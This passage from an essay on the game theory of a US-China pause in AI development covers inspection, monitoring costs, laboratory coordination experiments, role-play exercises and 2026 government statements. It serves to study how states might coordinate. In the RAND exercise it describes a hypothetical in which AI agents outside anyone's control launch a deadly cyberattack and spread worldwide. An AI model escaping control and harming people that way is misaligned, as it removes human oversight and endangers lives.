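
Suppose a paused state has a probability d of discovering a secret violation early enough to rejoin the race on equal terms. When it does, both states end up with the payoff from a mutual race. Detection therefore reduces the cheater's gain and the victim's loss at the same time. In the LessWrong model, it multiplies the trust threshold by 1 − d:

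| Risk of catastrophe | No inspection | 50% chance of detection | 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 211% | 106% | 42% |
| 10% | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| 20% | 44% | 22% | 9% |

At a 5% risk, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma without inspection. Once the chance of detection exceeds about 53%, a state no longer gains by cheating on a paused rival, and they are in an assurance game. At a 20% risk, they are in an assurance game even without inspection, and inspection reduces how much they need to trust each other. The two governments that mistook each other for sceptics could pause if inspectors had more than a 10% chance of catching a violation in time.

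These figures assume that a state still has an even chance of winning when it discovers a violation. If it finds out late, the cheater keeps a lead. Aarne and Petrie (2025) study how large that lead can be before an agreement breaks down, in *Part III* of a series on hardware that would let owners of AI chips prove how they use them. They give the cooperative outcome a value of 1 and count both defeat and catastrophe as 0. If winning is worth 1.5 and an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of catastrophe, cheating is better than cooperating only for a state that expects at least a 74% chance of winning after it cheats. With quick detection, that chance should stay closer to 50%.

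The result depends on how much a state values winning. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, cheating is worthwhile at a 56% chance of victory, and inspectors would have to discover a violation almost at once. Aarne and Petrie also admit that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. Counting defeat as better than catastrophe would make cheating somewhat more tempting.

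They compare using such chips to report violations with using them to block forbidden work altogether. If the chips only report violations, each state still has a large stock of computing power that it could switch to forbidden work as soon as the agreement failed, which could start a very fast race. If the chips block the work, a state that got around the restrictions would have a bigger advantage, because its rival's chips would still be locked.

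### Punishing a violation later

Inspection can also support a pause by making punishment possible. Abraham and colleagues study this in a repeated version of their model, in which the countries choose each round until artificial general intelligence arrives. The countries follow a grim trigger strategy, meaning both are careful until one accelerates, and then both accelerate in every later round.

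In a prisoner's dilemma, the threat of later punishment cannot sustain a pause if the countries know exactly when the last round will be. Both would accelerate in that round because neither could punish the other afterward. Restraint in the round before would then gain them nothing, so they would accelerate there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Cooperation is possible only because nobody knows when the decisive system will arrive.

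The countries in the earlier example of this model with a shared cost of 1 are in a prisoner's dilemma if they choose only once. Now suppose that in every round before the technology arrives, a country gets 1 if both are careful, 0.5 if both accelerate and 1.5 if it accelerates alone. The countries can sustain restraint under Abraham and colleagues' formula if the chance of arrival is 50% per round, but not if it is 70%.

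The example assumes that careful development leaves the countries better off in the meantime than a mutual race. This could be true if racing wastes money or causes accidents. If faster development instead brings higher profits and better weapons every year, the countries lose by being patient, and a permanent race is not much of a punishment.

Punishment also requires each country to notice when the other accelerates, as Abraham and colleagues point out, but a country can get this wrong. Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish mistrust, which is uncertainty about a rival's preferences or capabilities, from misperception, which is an inaccurate view of its actions. If both states can see the same mistaken report, they can eventually return to cooperation. If only one of them sees it, the other does not know why its rival has turned hostile and may conclude that the rival was never trustworthy,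 so a single mistake can lead to lasting conflict.

An AI agreement would probably be safer if inspectors gave their findings to both governments. Secret intelligence might detect more violations, but a government could act on a false report that its rival had never seen and so could not correct.

### What inspectors see

States have used inspection less than its usefulness would suggest. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of cheating can't fully explain this, because a state can usually prove that it is complying by letting the other side look. But inspectors may also learn things that would help their own government in a war or an arms race.

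In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may secretly build weapons and the other may monitor it. An agreement has to meet two requirements:

- **Transparency:** the monitoring state must be likely enough to detect cheating that the other state prefers to comply.
- **Security:** the monitoring state must not learn so much that it would rather break the agreement and use what it has learned.

Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements, so the states fail to reach an agreement even though one would save them both money.

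Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that time covered only large warships, which spies could count without inspectors. During the Cold War, the superpowers likewise limited mainly weapons that each could monitor from outside.

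There are two opposing views of what this means for AI. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military AI are almost impossible to tell apart and both are spreading through the whole economy. Inspectors would have to look at algorithms, training data and patterns of use, which could reveal industrial secrets and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies instead agree on standards that make military AI recognizable.

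Katzke and Futerman accept this argument for AI in general but not for superintelligence. They expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres visible to satellites, and states could keep these separate from the computers that run military systems. States might also accept exposing some secrets to avoid a catastrophe.

Katzke and Futerman have the better case if a pause covers only the largest training projects, since inspectors would not need to examine every use of AI. But their case depends on dangerous systems continuing to need huge, concentrated facilities. They concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or get the same results with much less computing power. Inspectors would then have to look inside more buildings and software, which would make Vaynman and Volpe's objection much stronger.

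### A pause that becomes harder to hold

Monitoring may also become less effective during the pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between a leading country and one that is six months behind. Both stop improving their AI but continue safety research and keep acquiring computing power. A country that secretly resumed development later in the pause could therefore advance faster, and its rival would have less time to respond.

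Gan assumes a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it advances secretly and its rival does not respond, and 0.6 if it pauses alone. Without monitoring, both countries race. With monitoring, a country that discovers a violation in time restarts its own development, and both get 1.0, as in a mutual race.

A country that cheats therefore gets 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and 3.2 if not. If the chance of timely detection is about 32%, cheating averages 2.5, the same as complying. A somewhat higher chance is enough to deter cheating, even though most secret advances would still succeed. The deterrent is the risk of being caught, so a country that was sure of escaping detection would still cheat.

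Both countries must also be willing to pay for the monitoring. Each gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a mutual race, so neither will spend more than that. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a halted leader, so inspectors have 12 months to discover a secret advance. The cheapest monitoring that deters such an advance costs each country about 0.86. As computing power grows, the available time falls to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two, so inspectors have to work faster, which costs more.

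Under Gan's assumptions, the cost reaches 1.5 after 18.9 months, when the follower could catch up in about 6.9 months. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost the countries more than the pause is worth to them. The date depends heavily on the assumptions:

| | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
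| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both countries also commit to the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Equal countries, where a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Equal countries, where a 6-month lead is decisive | Never possible |

Shared safety research makes the pause more valuable, so each country is less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for monitoring. The pause is harder to hold when the countries are equally advanced in AI, because neither has a lead that would give it time to respond if the other cheated.

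Gan set the payoffs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts, but the growth of computing power is still a problem for long agreements. Gan applies the model to a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to pause from 2035 to 2040. In the main example, a pause would become too expensive to monitor in less than a third of that time. The countries could extend it by finding cheaper ways to monitor each other, or by limiting the production of new chips to slow the growth of computing power.

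Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets that inspectors might learn. If exposing those secrets harmed each country as much as the monitoring itself, the total burden would double, and the pause would be impossible from the start. But Gan also assumes that a follower wins something decisive as soon as it overtakes the paused leader. In the same calculations, a leader that did nothing until its scheduled restart would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If only that mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

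Very high risk can prevent monitoring from deterring the follower. In Gan's main example, a mutual race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. In an alternative version, the chance is 80% if the race begins at the start of the pause. A leader that discovered a violation would then rather stay paused than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. At the original cost of monitoring, the pause could then hold only until about month 10.

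Monitoring does not guarantee a pause either, because a mutual race remains an equilibrium in Gan's model even after both countries have accepted inspections. Each still needs some trust in the other. Suppose both pay for as much monitoring as they are willing to. By the model's formula for the trust threshold, the follower must then be about 36% sure at the start of the pause that the leader is complying, about 60% sure after a year, and certain at 18.9 months.

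A government might also demand more than deterrence, such as a 90% chance of catching a secret advance in time. That would take about six times as much monitoring as deterrence requires at the start and would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause. A pause on Gan's terms is therefore possible only between governments that accept a substantial chance of missing a violation because they expect the other side not to risk one.

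## Laboratory experiments and role-play exercises

The trust threshold is how confident a state has to be before pausing is its best choice. To test whether people with that much confidence actually cooperate, economists have paid participants to play stag hunts, where choosing "stag" corresponds to pausing and choosing "hare" to racing.

### What people do in a stag hunt

In the most systematic of these experiments, 70 Brown University undergraduates played 16 different stag hunts at once in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner every round. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, paid each student for one game chosen at random, at $35 per 100 points. Two stag players always got 90 points each and two hare players 60. The other two payoffs varied, which changed the trust threshold. Seven of the games came out as follows:

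| Hare alone (T) | Stag alone (S) | Trust threshold | Chose stag, round 1 | Chose stag, round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 24% | 84% | 97% |
| 45 | 30 | 40% | 74% | 80% |
| 25 | 10 | 43% | 63% | 57% |
| 45 | 20 | 47% | 59% | 40% |
| 65 | 20 | 62% | 47% | 20% |
| 85 | 40 | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 85 | 10 | 91% | 40% | 9% |

The students generally chose stag less often as the threshold rose, but neither the better joint outcome nor risk dominance fully explains their choices. Nearly all of them would have chosen stag in every game if they had always aimed for the better joint outcome, and if they had followed risk dominance, nearly all would have chosen stag when the threshold was below 50% and hare when it was above. In the game with a threshold of 47%, most students ended up choosing hare although stag was risk-dominant. In the game with a threshold of 80%, half were still choosing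 stag in the last round.

Groups playing the same game could also reach very different outcomes. With a threshold of 43%, stag play rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another. Early experience seems to have mattered a lot, since a player who meets several hare players has reason to expect others to play hare too.

Dal Bó and colleagues also pooled eight earlier experiments with 970 players. Again, people chose stag more often when the trust threshold was low. But among games in which hare was risk-dominant, the share choosing stag by the eighth round ranged from 0% to 90%. How often players expected to meet the same partner again may partly explain the difference.

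Most of those players had faced only one game at a time. When Dal Bó and colleagues gave other students a single game, stag became more common. With a threshold of 62%, it rose to high levels with practice instead of falling to 20%. This is mildly encouraging for the United States and China, which deal with each other constantly. Small private doubts would lead two perfectly calculating governments with a similar threshold to race, but real people sometimes cooperate. However, the students were playing for about $35, and those who trusted the wrong partner lost only part of that.

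Dislike of risk does not explain the failures. Dal Bó and colleagues paid another 70 students in chances to win a fixed prize, a method meant to make people indifferent to risk. These students behaved much like the earlier ones. Some people seem more willing than others to act on trust. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025) found in *Coordination and Cooperation* that people who choose stag are also more likely to cooperate in repeated games. The outcome between two governments may therefore depend partly on who leads them.

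### Messages, incentives and group size

Aumann doubted that promises would help in an assurance game. Russell Cooper and three co-authors tested promises in 1992 with a game in which two players who both chose stag got 1,000 points each, a player who chose hare got 800 whatever the partner did, and a player who chose stag alone got nothing. The points were chances to win money. Stag was the better choice only if the partner was more than 80% likely to choose it too. Without messages, both partners chose hare in 97% of the later pairings. When one partner could announce a choice beforehand, both chose stag about half the time. When both could, they both chose stag about 90% of the time.

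These announcements worked even though they were not binding. But a player who planned to choose hare had no reason to lie, since hare paid 800 whatever the other player did. In 2001 Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton tested payoffs like those in Aumann's example, which do give such a player a reason to lie, and found that agreements to cooperate were more fragile. Two governments exchanging promises to pause would be closer to the 2001 game than to Cooper's.

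Larger incentives can make cooperation less likely. In a 2001 study, Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck had 192 people play for 75 rounds in three games that all had a trust threshold of 80%. The right reply to a hare player was worth 12, 20 or 40 points, depending on the game, and the reward for the right reply to a stag player rose in proportion. Players were more likely to settle on hare when the right reply was worth more, probably because the higher stakes made them less willing to take a chance on their partners.

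Raising all the stakes of an AI race in proportion could have the same effect if the trust threshold is high. Greater fear of catastrophe, by contrast, lowers the trust threshold.

Group size also matters. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports an experiment in which groups of 14 to 16 students played ten rounds, each choosing a number from 1 to 7 in every round. A player's pay depended on their own number and the lowest number anyone chose. Each player got $1.30 for the round if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 got only $0.10.

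In every large group, the lowest number chosen soon fell to 1 and stayed there. But when the same two people played together throughout, 12 of 14 pairs settled on 7. Everyone knew the payoffs. Crawford (1997) points out in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* that the players were uncertain only about one another's choices. A pause that depends on two states is therefore much more promising than one that any of fifteen states could end.

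### Paying to prevent a shared disaster

In 2008, a team led by the biologist Manfred Milinski added the risk of a shared disaster to a contribution game. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the design, in which six players got €40 each and had ten rounds to put a total of €120 into a common fund. In each round, a player could give nothing, €2 or €4. If the group reached the target, everyone kept whatever they had not given. If it didn't, they lost all of that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

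An equal share of the target was €20. The table gives the amount each player could expect to keep if everyone gave that much and if nobody gave anything, along with the groups that succeeded:

| Risk of losing everything | All give €20 | Nobody gives | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10% risk, the players were better off if they all ignored the danger, which makes the game Deadlock. At 50%, ignoring the danger and reaching the target were equally good for them. They had a clear common interest in reaching the target only at 90%.

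Even then, half the groups failed, although players needed little trust in one another for giving to be the better choice. Suppose a player can give either €20 or nothing, and expects the other five either all to give their shares or all to give nothing. At a 90% risk, giving is better if there is more than an 11% chance that the others will give.

The actual game was harder because players could give any amount and hope that the others would make up the difference. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, most groups narrowly missed the target, so they gave most of what was needed and still faced the disaster. A pause could fail in the same way if each state decided its own fair share of restraint.

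Governments also answer to people at home. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) had representatives play a similar game for their groups, which could re-elect them or vote them out. Voters favoured representatives who gave little and got the others to compensate. Groups can still prevent the disaster this way, but only if someone makes up the difference, which neither Washington nor Beijing would find easy to defend at home.

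*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that groups in this kind of game also did better when players could share how they felt and what they expected. Messages did not change the behaviour of committed free riders, but they helped cooperative players keep cooperating after the group had fallen behind.

### When nobody knows where the danger point is

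Milinski's players knew how much they had to contribute to prevent a catastrophe. In 2012 the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied what happens without that knowledge. Groups of ten students could pay to reduce imaginary greenhouse gas emissions. In one version, they knew that 150 units of reductions would prevent a catastrophe. In another, they knew only that the necessary amount was between 100 and 200.

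As a simplified example, suppose ten players must together supply exactly 150 units to prevent a catastrophe in which each would lose 15 points. The first 100 units are free, and a player gives up 1 point for each further unit they supply. If the players split the remaining 50 units equally, each supplies 5. A player who supplies one unit less saves 1 point but loses 15, so supplying the full share is the best choice for anyone who expects the others to do so. It is also an equilibrium for no one to supply any of the 50 units, because a player acting alone would have to give up 50 points to avoid losing 15. The players therefore have a coordination problem much like an assurance game.

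The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again if the necessary amount is equally likely to be any number from 101 to 200. Supplying one unit less then raises the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which costs the player 0.15 points on average and saves 1. Each player therefore gains by supplying less, but each unit withheld costs the ten players 1.5 points between them, more than the point saved. If they all reason this way, they pay for no units and each lose 15, although complete safety would have cost them only 10 each.

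The students behaved much as this reasoning predicts. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* summarizes the experiments since then, reporting that groups can stay on the safe side of a known danger point, but that catastrophe is "all but guaranteed" when the location of that point is uncertain. Even then, players cooperated more than they would have with no danger point. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did little harm, because players still knew what they had to do to prevent it.

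A narrow range of uncertainty may be tolerable. In the example, each player has reason to supply the last unit if there are fewer than 15 possible danger points, because that unit then reduces the expected loss by more than 1 point. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested for such a dividing line and found that behaviour changed sharply around it. Barrett told Climate Central, an American climate news organisation, that uncertainty about the climate would have to be almost zero for countries to cooperate, and that science could never reduce it that far.

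AI looks much more like the version with an unknown danger point. Nobody knows how capable a system has to be before people lose control of it, and estimates vary widely. A government considering a slightly more powerful system can always tell itself that this step will probably be safe. If each step brings a definite advantage and only a small extra risk, two governments could keep taking steps until one of them passes the danger point.

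But the comparison with ten players makes AI look worse than it is. With 100 possible danger points, ten players are in a dilemma if each would lose between 10 and 100 times as much from a catastrophe as from one more unit of restraint. For two players the range is only 50 to 100 times, because each bears half the total harm instead of a tenth. If the ratio is above 100, adding a unit of restraint is in each player's own interest, as long as that unit might prevent the catastrophe. Two states could therefore hold back without knowing where the danger point was if they feared extinction, but might not if they expected a severe but survivable disaster.

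The states could instead agree on an arbitrary line, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a system. They would then know exactly what counted as a violation. But a small violation would probably not cause a catastrophe, so fear of one would not be enough to deter it, and the states would still need inspections or penalties.

States could also try to locate the danger point more precisely. Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026), in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, model players who can pay to find out how much cooperation is necessary. Buying the information is worthwhile only if it costs much less than cooperating. When buyers share it with their group, cooperation begins at lower levels of risk, but large disinformation campaigns can almost destroy cooperation. The paper also describes a 2025 experiment by Xu and Stangenberg,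 in which groups contributed more when players could buy exact information, and more still when others could see that they had sought it. A state might likewise reassure its rival by studying the danger openly rather than in secret.

### An AI race played for money

Fernández Domingos and Han tested behaviour in an AI race more directly. They recruited 338 people online, paired them as rival companies and let them choose safe or unsafe development in each round. Safe development moved a company forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and averaged nine, and the company that got furthest won 100 points. A winner that had chosen unsafe development could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of a setback rose the more often the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

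Players also earned points in every round: 1 each if both were safe, 2 each if both were unsafe, 2.4 for being unsafe alone and 0.6 for being safe alone. Without the final prize and the setback, these payoffs form a Deadlock game, so the experiment's design favoured racing.

Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies. Always choosing unsafe development is an equilibrium when the maximum risk is 10% or 60%. At 90%, the only equilibrium is to start safely and then copy the rival. But people chose unsafe development about as often at 90% as at 60%. The rival's choice in the previous round best predicted a player's choice. Players who started unsafely were also more likely to make unsafe choices later.

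This pattern gives some hope for a pause that both sides can see, because people often responded to restraint with restraint, but it also means that one reckless move can set off others. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned this part of the analysis in advance, and each player's choices depended on the whole history of the game, so the link with the rival's last move may not be purely causal. The game also let only winners suffer a setback, so a company that lost the race had nothing to fear from the winner's carelessness, whereas a shared catastrophe would ruin both.

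### Experts playing governments

Role-play exercises come closer to the decisions governments would face, but they give researchers much less control. In the game *Intelligence Rising*, teams play the United States, China and AI companies from both countries. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. A typical game had 8 to 12 players. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

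Each turn represents two years. In it, a team chooses two policies and decides how to spend its research effort, and it can keep either secret. The teams work towards what the game calls radically transformative AI, roughly AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. If a team deploys such a system, whether it is safe depends partly on a dice roll.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe how often each outcome occurred but give few exact counts. When research was public, companies almost always raced. Governments usually competed by supporting their own companies, and in a large minority of games they competed directly. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. The parties agreed to slow down or develop the technology together in only a few games. When they did, the facilitator asked each party in secret whether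 it would comply, and usually at least one party with substantial research capacity did not comply.

No team delayed deploying a transformative system because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game and many of the players already worried about AI risk. But several teams often reached the technology in the same final turn, so a team that waited could expect another team to deploy. This is the late stage that Tan models, so racing at that point does not show whether the teams were in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

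The broken agreements could be more informative, but only if we knew whether players cheated because they feared others would or because they were greedy, which would point to a prisoner's dilemma. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not separate these motives. Their rules also rewarded winning, and they call the game implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one team's gain is another's loss. Players may also have deployed just to see how the story ended, which had no real consequences for them.

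Some things made cooperation easier. In almost every game, at least one team became an advocate for safety, sometimes halfway through, perhaps because its players had begun to see the danger. Games often ended better when the teams paused before reaching the most advanced AI, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that such pauses are less realistic. But trust often collapsed when the American presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in an election, because other teams no longer knew whether earlier agreements would hold.

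The facilitators changed their minds too, becoming more worried that a race would lead to war and more willing to accept a Chinese victory if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. They came to see such guarantees as often necessary for a good outcome. In terms of the models, a guarantee makes losing less terrible, so a state needs less trust before it will pause. It also makes racing less attractive by limiting what the winner can take. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that it is hard to see what would stop a state from breaking its promise once it had won.

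Their evidence has other weaknesses. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided what happened in it and then wrote about it. Completed reports covered only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans. The teams playing China took safety at least as seriously as those playing the United States, but this shows only how Western players imagine Beijing would behave.

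### Officials in an AI emergency

In RAND's *Day After AGI* exercises, 10 to 16 participants spend two hours playing the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of one scenario, beginning in spring 2025. According to the report, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials, including former deputy secretaries, and most of the others were analysts.

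The participants first learned of a huge cyberattack that had taken over vehicles, drones and infrastructure and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems around the world.

Their response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, they wanted China in an international coalition. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would have to work with China quickly to secure networks and stop the AI from spreading. They could not prepare for war with China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so they wanted better ways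 to trace an attack to its source.

After the second briefing, participants in all four sessions called international cooperation vital, including with China. This suggests that American officials can put rivalry aside when they are sure that both countries face the same enemy. But participants had confirmation that an AI was responsible, which removed the hardest doubt. In a real crisis, some American officials might still suspect China, and Chinese officials might suspect the United States. Nobody played the Chinese government, so the sessions did not test whether it would accept an offer to cooperate.

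They were also cooperating against an AI that was already loose, which is different from agreeing to stop building more powerful ones. In every session, at least some participants argued that the United States would need its own AI to defend against such attacks, and wanted plans to keep developing it during the crisis. Participants also worried that China or another state might exploit the emergency, and asked for ways to deter that. They wanted a private channel to Beijing about rogue AI set up in advance, so that both governments would already be familiar with the threat when they needed to act.

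## What government conduct and opinion surveys reveal

In an experiment, researchers decide what each outcome is worth to the players. With a government, outsiders have to infer the payoffs from what it does and what its officials say. Conduct alone is a poor guide because states race in a prisoner's dilemma and also in an assurance game if they do not trust each other.

A race is weaker evidence of a prisoner's dilemma when states mistrust each other, because mistrustful states may also race in an assurance game. Suppose an observer initially considers the two games equally likely, and states always race in a prisoner's dilemma. If mistrustful states have an 80% chance of racing in an assurance game, seeing a race should raise the observer's estimate that the game is a prisoner's dilemma from 50% to only 56%. If the states trusted each other enough to reduce that chance to 20%, the estimate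 should rise to 83%. The United States and China are much closer to the first case, so the speed at which their companies are developing AI is weak evidence about either government's payoffs.

### Observations that would tell the games apart

It is more informative to see how a state responds when its rival changes course or makes an offer. These are the best replies in three of the games:

| | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
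|---|---|---|---|
| The rival is expected to race | Race | Race | Race |
| The rival offers a halt that both sides can enforce | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
| The rival halts, and racing would bring no penalty | Race | Race | Pause |

A state in a prisoner's dilemma would accept an enforceable halt, because it prefers a mutual pause to a mutual race. Acceptance therefore does not prove that the state is in an assurance game. Refusal suggests Deadlock, although a state might also refuse because it fears what inspectors would learn or doubts that the enforcement would work.

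Only the test in the last row distinguishes a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game. It is also the riskiest to run, because the state that halts first gets the worst payoff if it has misjudged its rival. A government could try a smaller version by stopping one large, visible project for a few months and watching how its rival responded. But a rival that carried on might be waiting to see whether the halt was real.

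Spending on verification is also useful evidence, depending on what it pays for. States in either game may pay for inspections, and even a state in Deadlock may want them as a way to spy. But before any penalties exist, a state in a prisoner's dilemma gains nothing by proving that it has stopped, because its rival would race anyway. A government that opened its own data centres to foreign inspectors before it had an enforceable agreement would therefore give unusually good evidence that it was in an assurance game.

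Neither Washington nor Beijing has done anything like this, so most of the available evidence consists of statements and of much smaller agreements.

### What Washington says about the prize and the danger

American officials talk more about winning than about catastrophe. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. Rendall and colleagues quote its promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" and its aim of "global AI dominance", and conclude that the administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intended. The plan recommended research on understanding and controlling AI systems, so its drafters saw some risk, but they treated safety as something to work on during the race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China had gone further, recommending a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project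 to acquire artificial general intelligence.

President Trump spoke more directly in September 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had just urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had publicly agreed. According to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), Trump told reporters on 13 September that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that there could be some guardrails but said that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen" and that he expected AI to do much more good than harm. CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026) reports that he described the warnings even more harshly.

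Taken literally, these remarks combine a low probability of catastrophe with a high value for winning, which produces a prisoner's dilemma in the models. They may fit Deadlock even better, because a leader who thinks AI will do far more good than harm could prefer a mutual race to a mutual halt, and would then refuse a pause even if China were certain to comply.

Trump also suggested that winning would help to address the risks. This resembles the reasoning behind Tan's "saviour premium", under which stronger evidence of danger is a reason to hurry.

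Other American politicians quoted in the same report weigh the danger differently. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away", but not if they meant losing the American lead, which he said would threaten national security. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, wanted to slow development down. Johnson's position is compatible with an assurance game, because he objected to falling behind and did not say what he would want if China slowed down as well. A single set of payoffs for "the United States" leaves out these differences, and an election can change whose view guides policy.

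The administration's trade policy also fits poorly with a belief that the winner will dominate the world. In November 2026 it still allowed China to buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, under licence. A government that expected AI to settle the balance of power for good would probably not let its rival buy any advanced chips, unless it thought the sales would keep the rival dependent. Trump may have meant only that the leader in AI will have the stronger economy and armed forces. That prize is large but much smaller than permanent supremacy, and a smaller prize lowers the risk threshold.

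### What Beijing says about control

Xi Jinping has spoken more about the danger. At the White House on 24 September 2026, he said that the two leading AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasts this appeal with Trump's resistance to new curbs. The two leaders differed again at a summit of Asia-Pacific countries in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Trump opposed global regulation of AI and Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

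Xi's words show that the Chinese leadership is willing to name loss of control as a shared problem, but not how likely Xi thinks it is or how bad he thinks it would be compared with losing to the United States. A loss of "human control" could mean a superintelligence that nobody can stop, weapons that fire without an order, or chatbots that say things the Communist Party forbids.

Aumann's objection to promises also gives a strategic reason to discount the appeal. A state that is behind benefits from the leader's restraint whatever it plans to do itself, so a Chinese government would have good reason to urge caution on Washington whether it had decided to race or sincerely feared losing control of AI.

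Trump's remarks could also be strategic, since a leader may want a rival to believe that he will never stop first. That would give him a reason to insist on racing, but not to deny the danger. If the denial convinces Beijing that Washington doubts the danger and will race whatever happens, an alarmed Chinese government has less reason to hold back. Public statements can therefore make a pause harder to reach even if they misrepresent what a president believes.

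Public statements may misrepresent governments' positions in this case. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, September 2026) described the two governments as discussing guardrails in private while Trump rejected them in public.

### What each expects of the other

Officials say less about what they think their rival intends than about what they think winning would bring. American officials usually describe China as a danger to guard against. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that American companies had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists American accusations of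 AI theft among the obstacles to cooperation.

These statements concern what China does while the United States is also competing. Determining which game the American government is in requires knowing what it would do if it were sure that China had stopped. Trump did not address that possibility in September. Vice President Vance had come closer in 2025, when he said he did not know whether the government could pause, because China might continue. His answer is consistent with an assurance game, since the obstacle he named was China's behaviour, not the loss of a chance to win.

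### What the two governments agreed in 2026

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. In July, Reuters reported that the talks would take place in September, before Xi's visit to Washington (AsiaOne, *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say*, 2026). Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met on 20 September. The official Chinese account called the exchanges candid and constructive (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Bessent said that Washington wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026).

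After Xi's visit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, though the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

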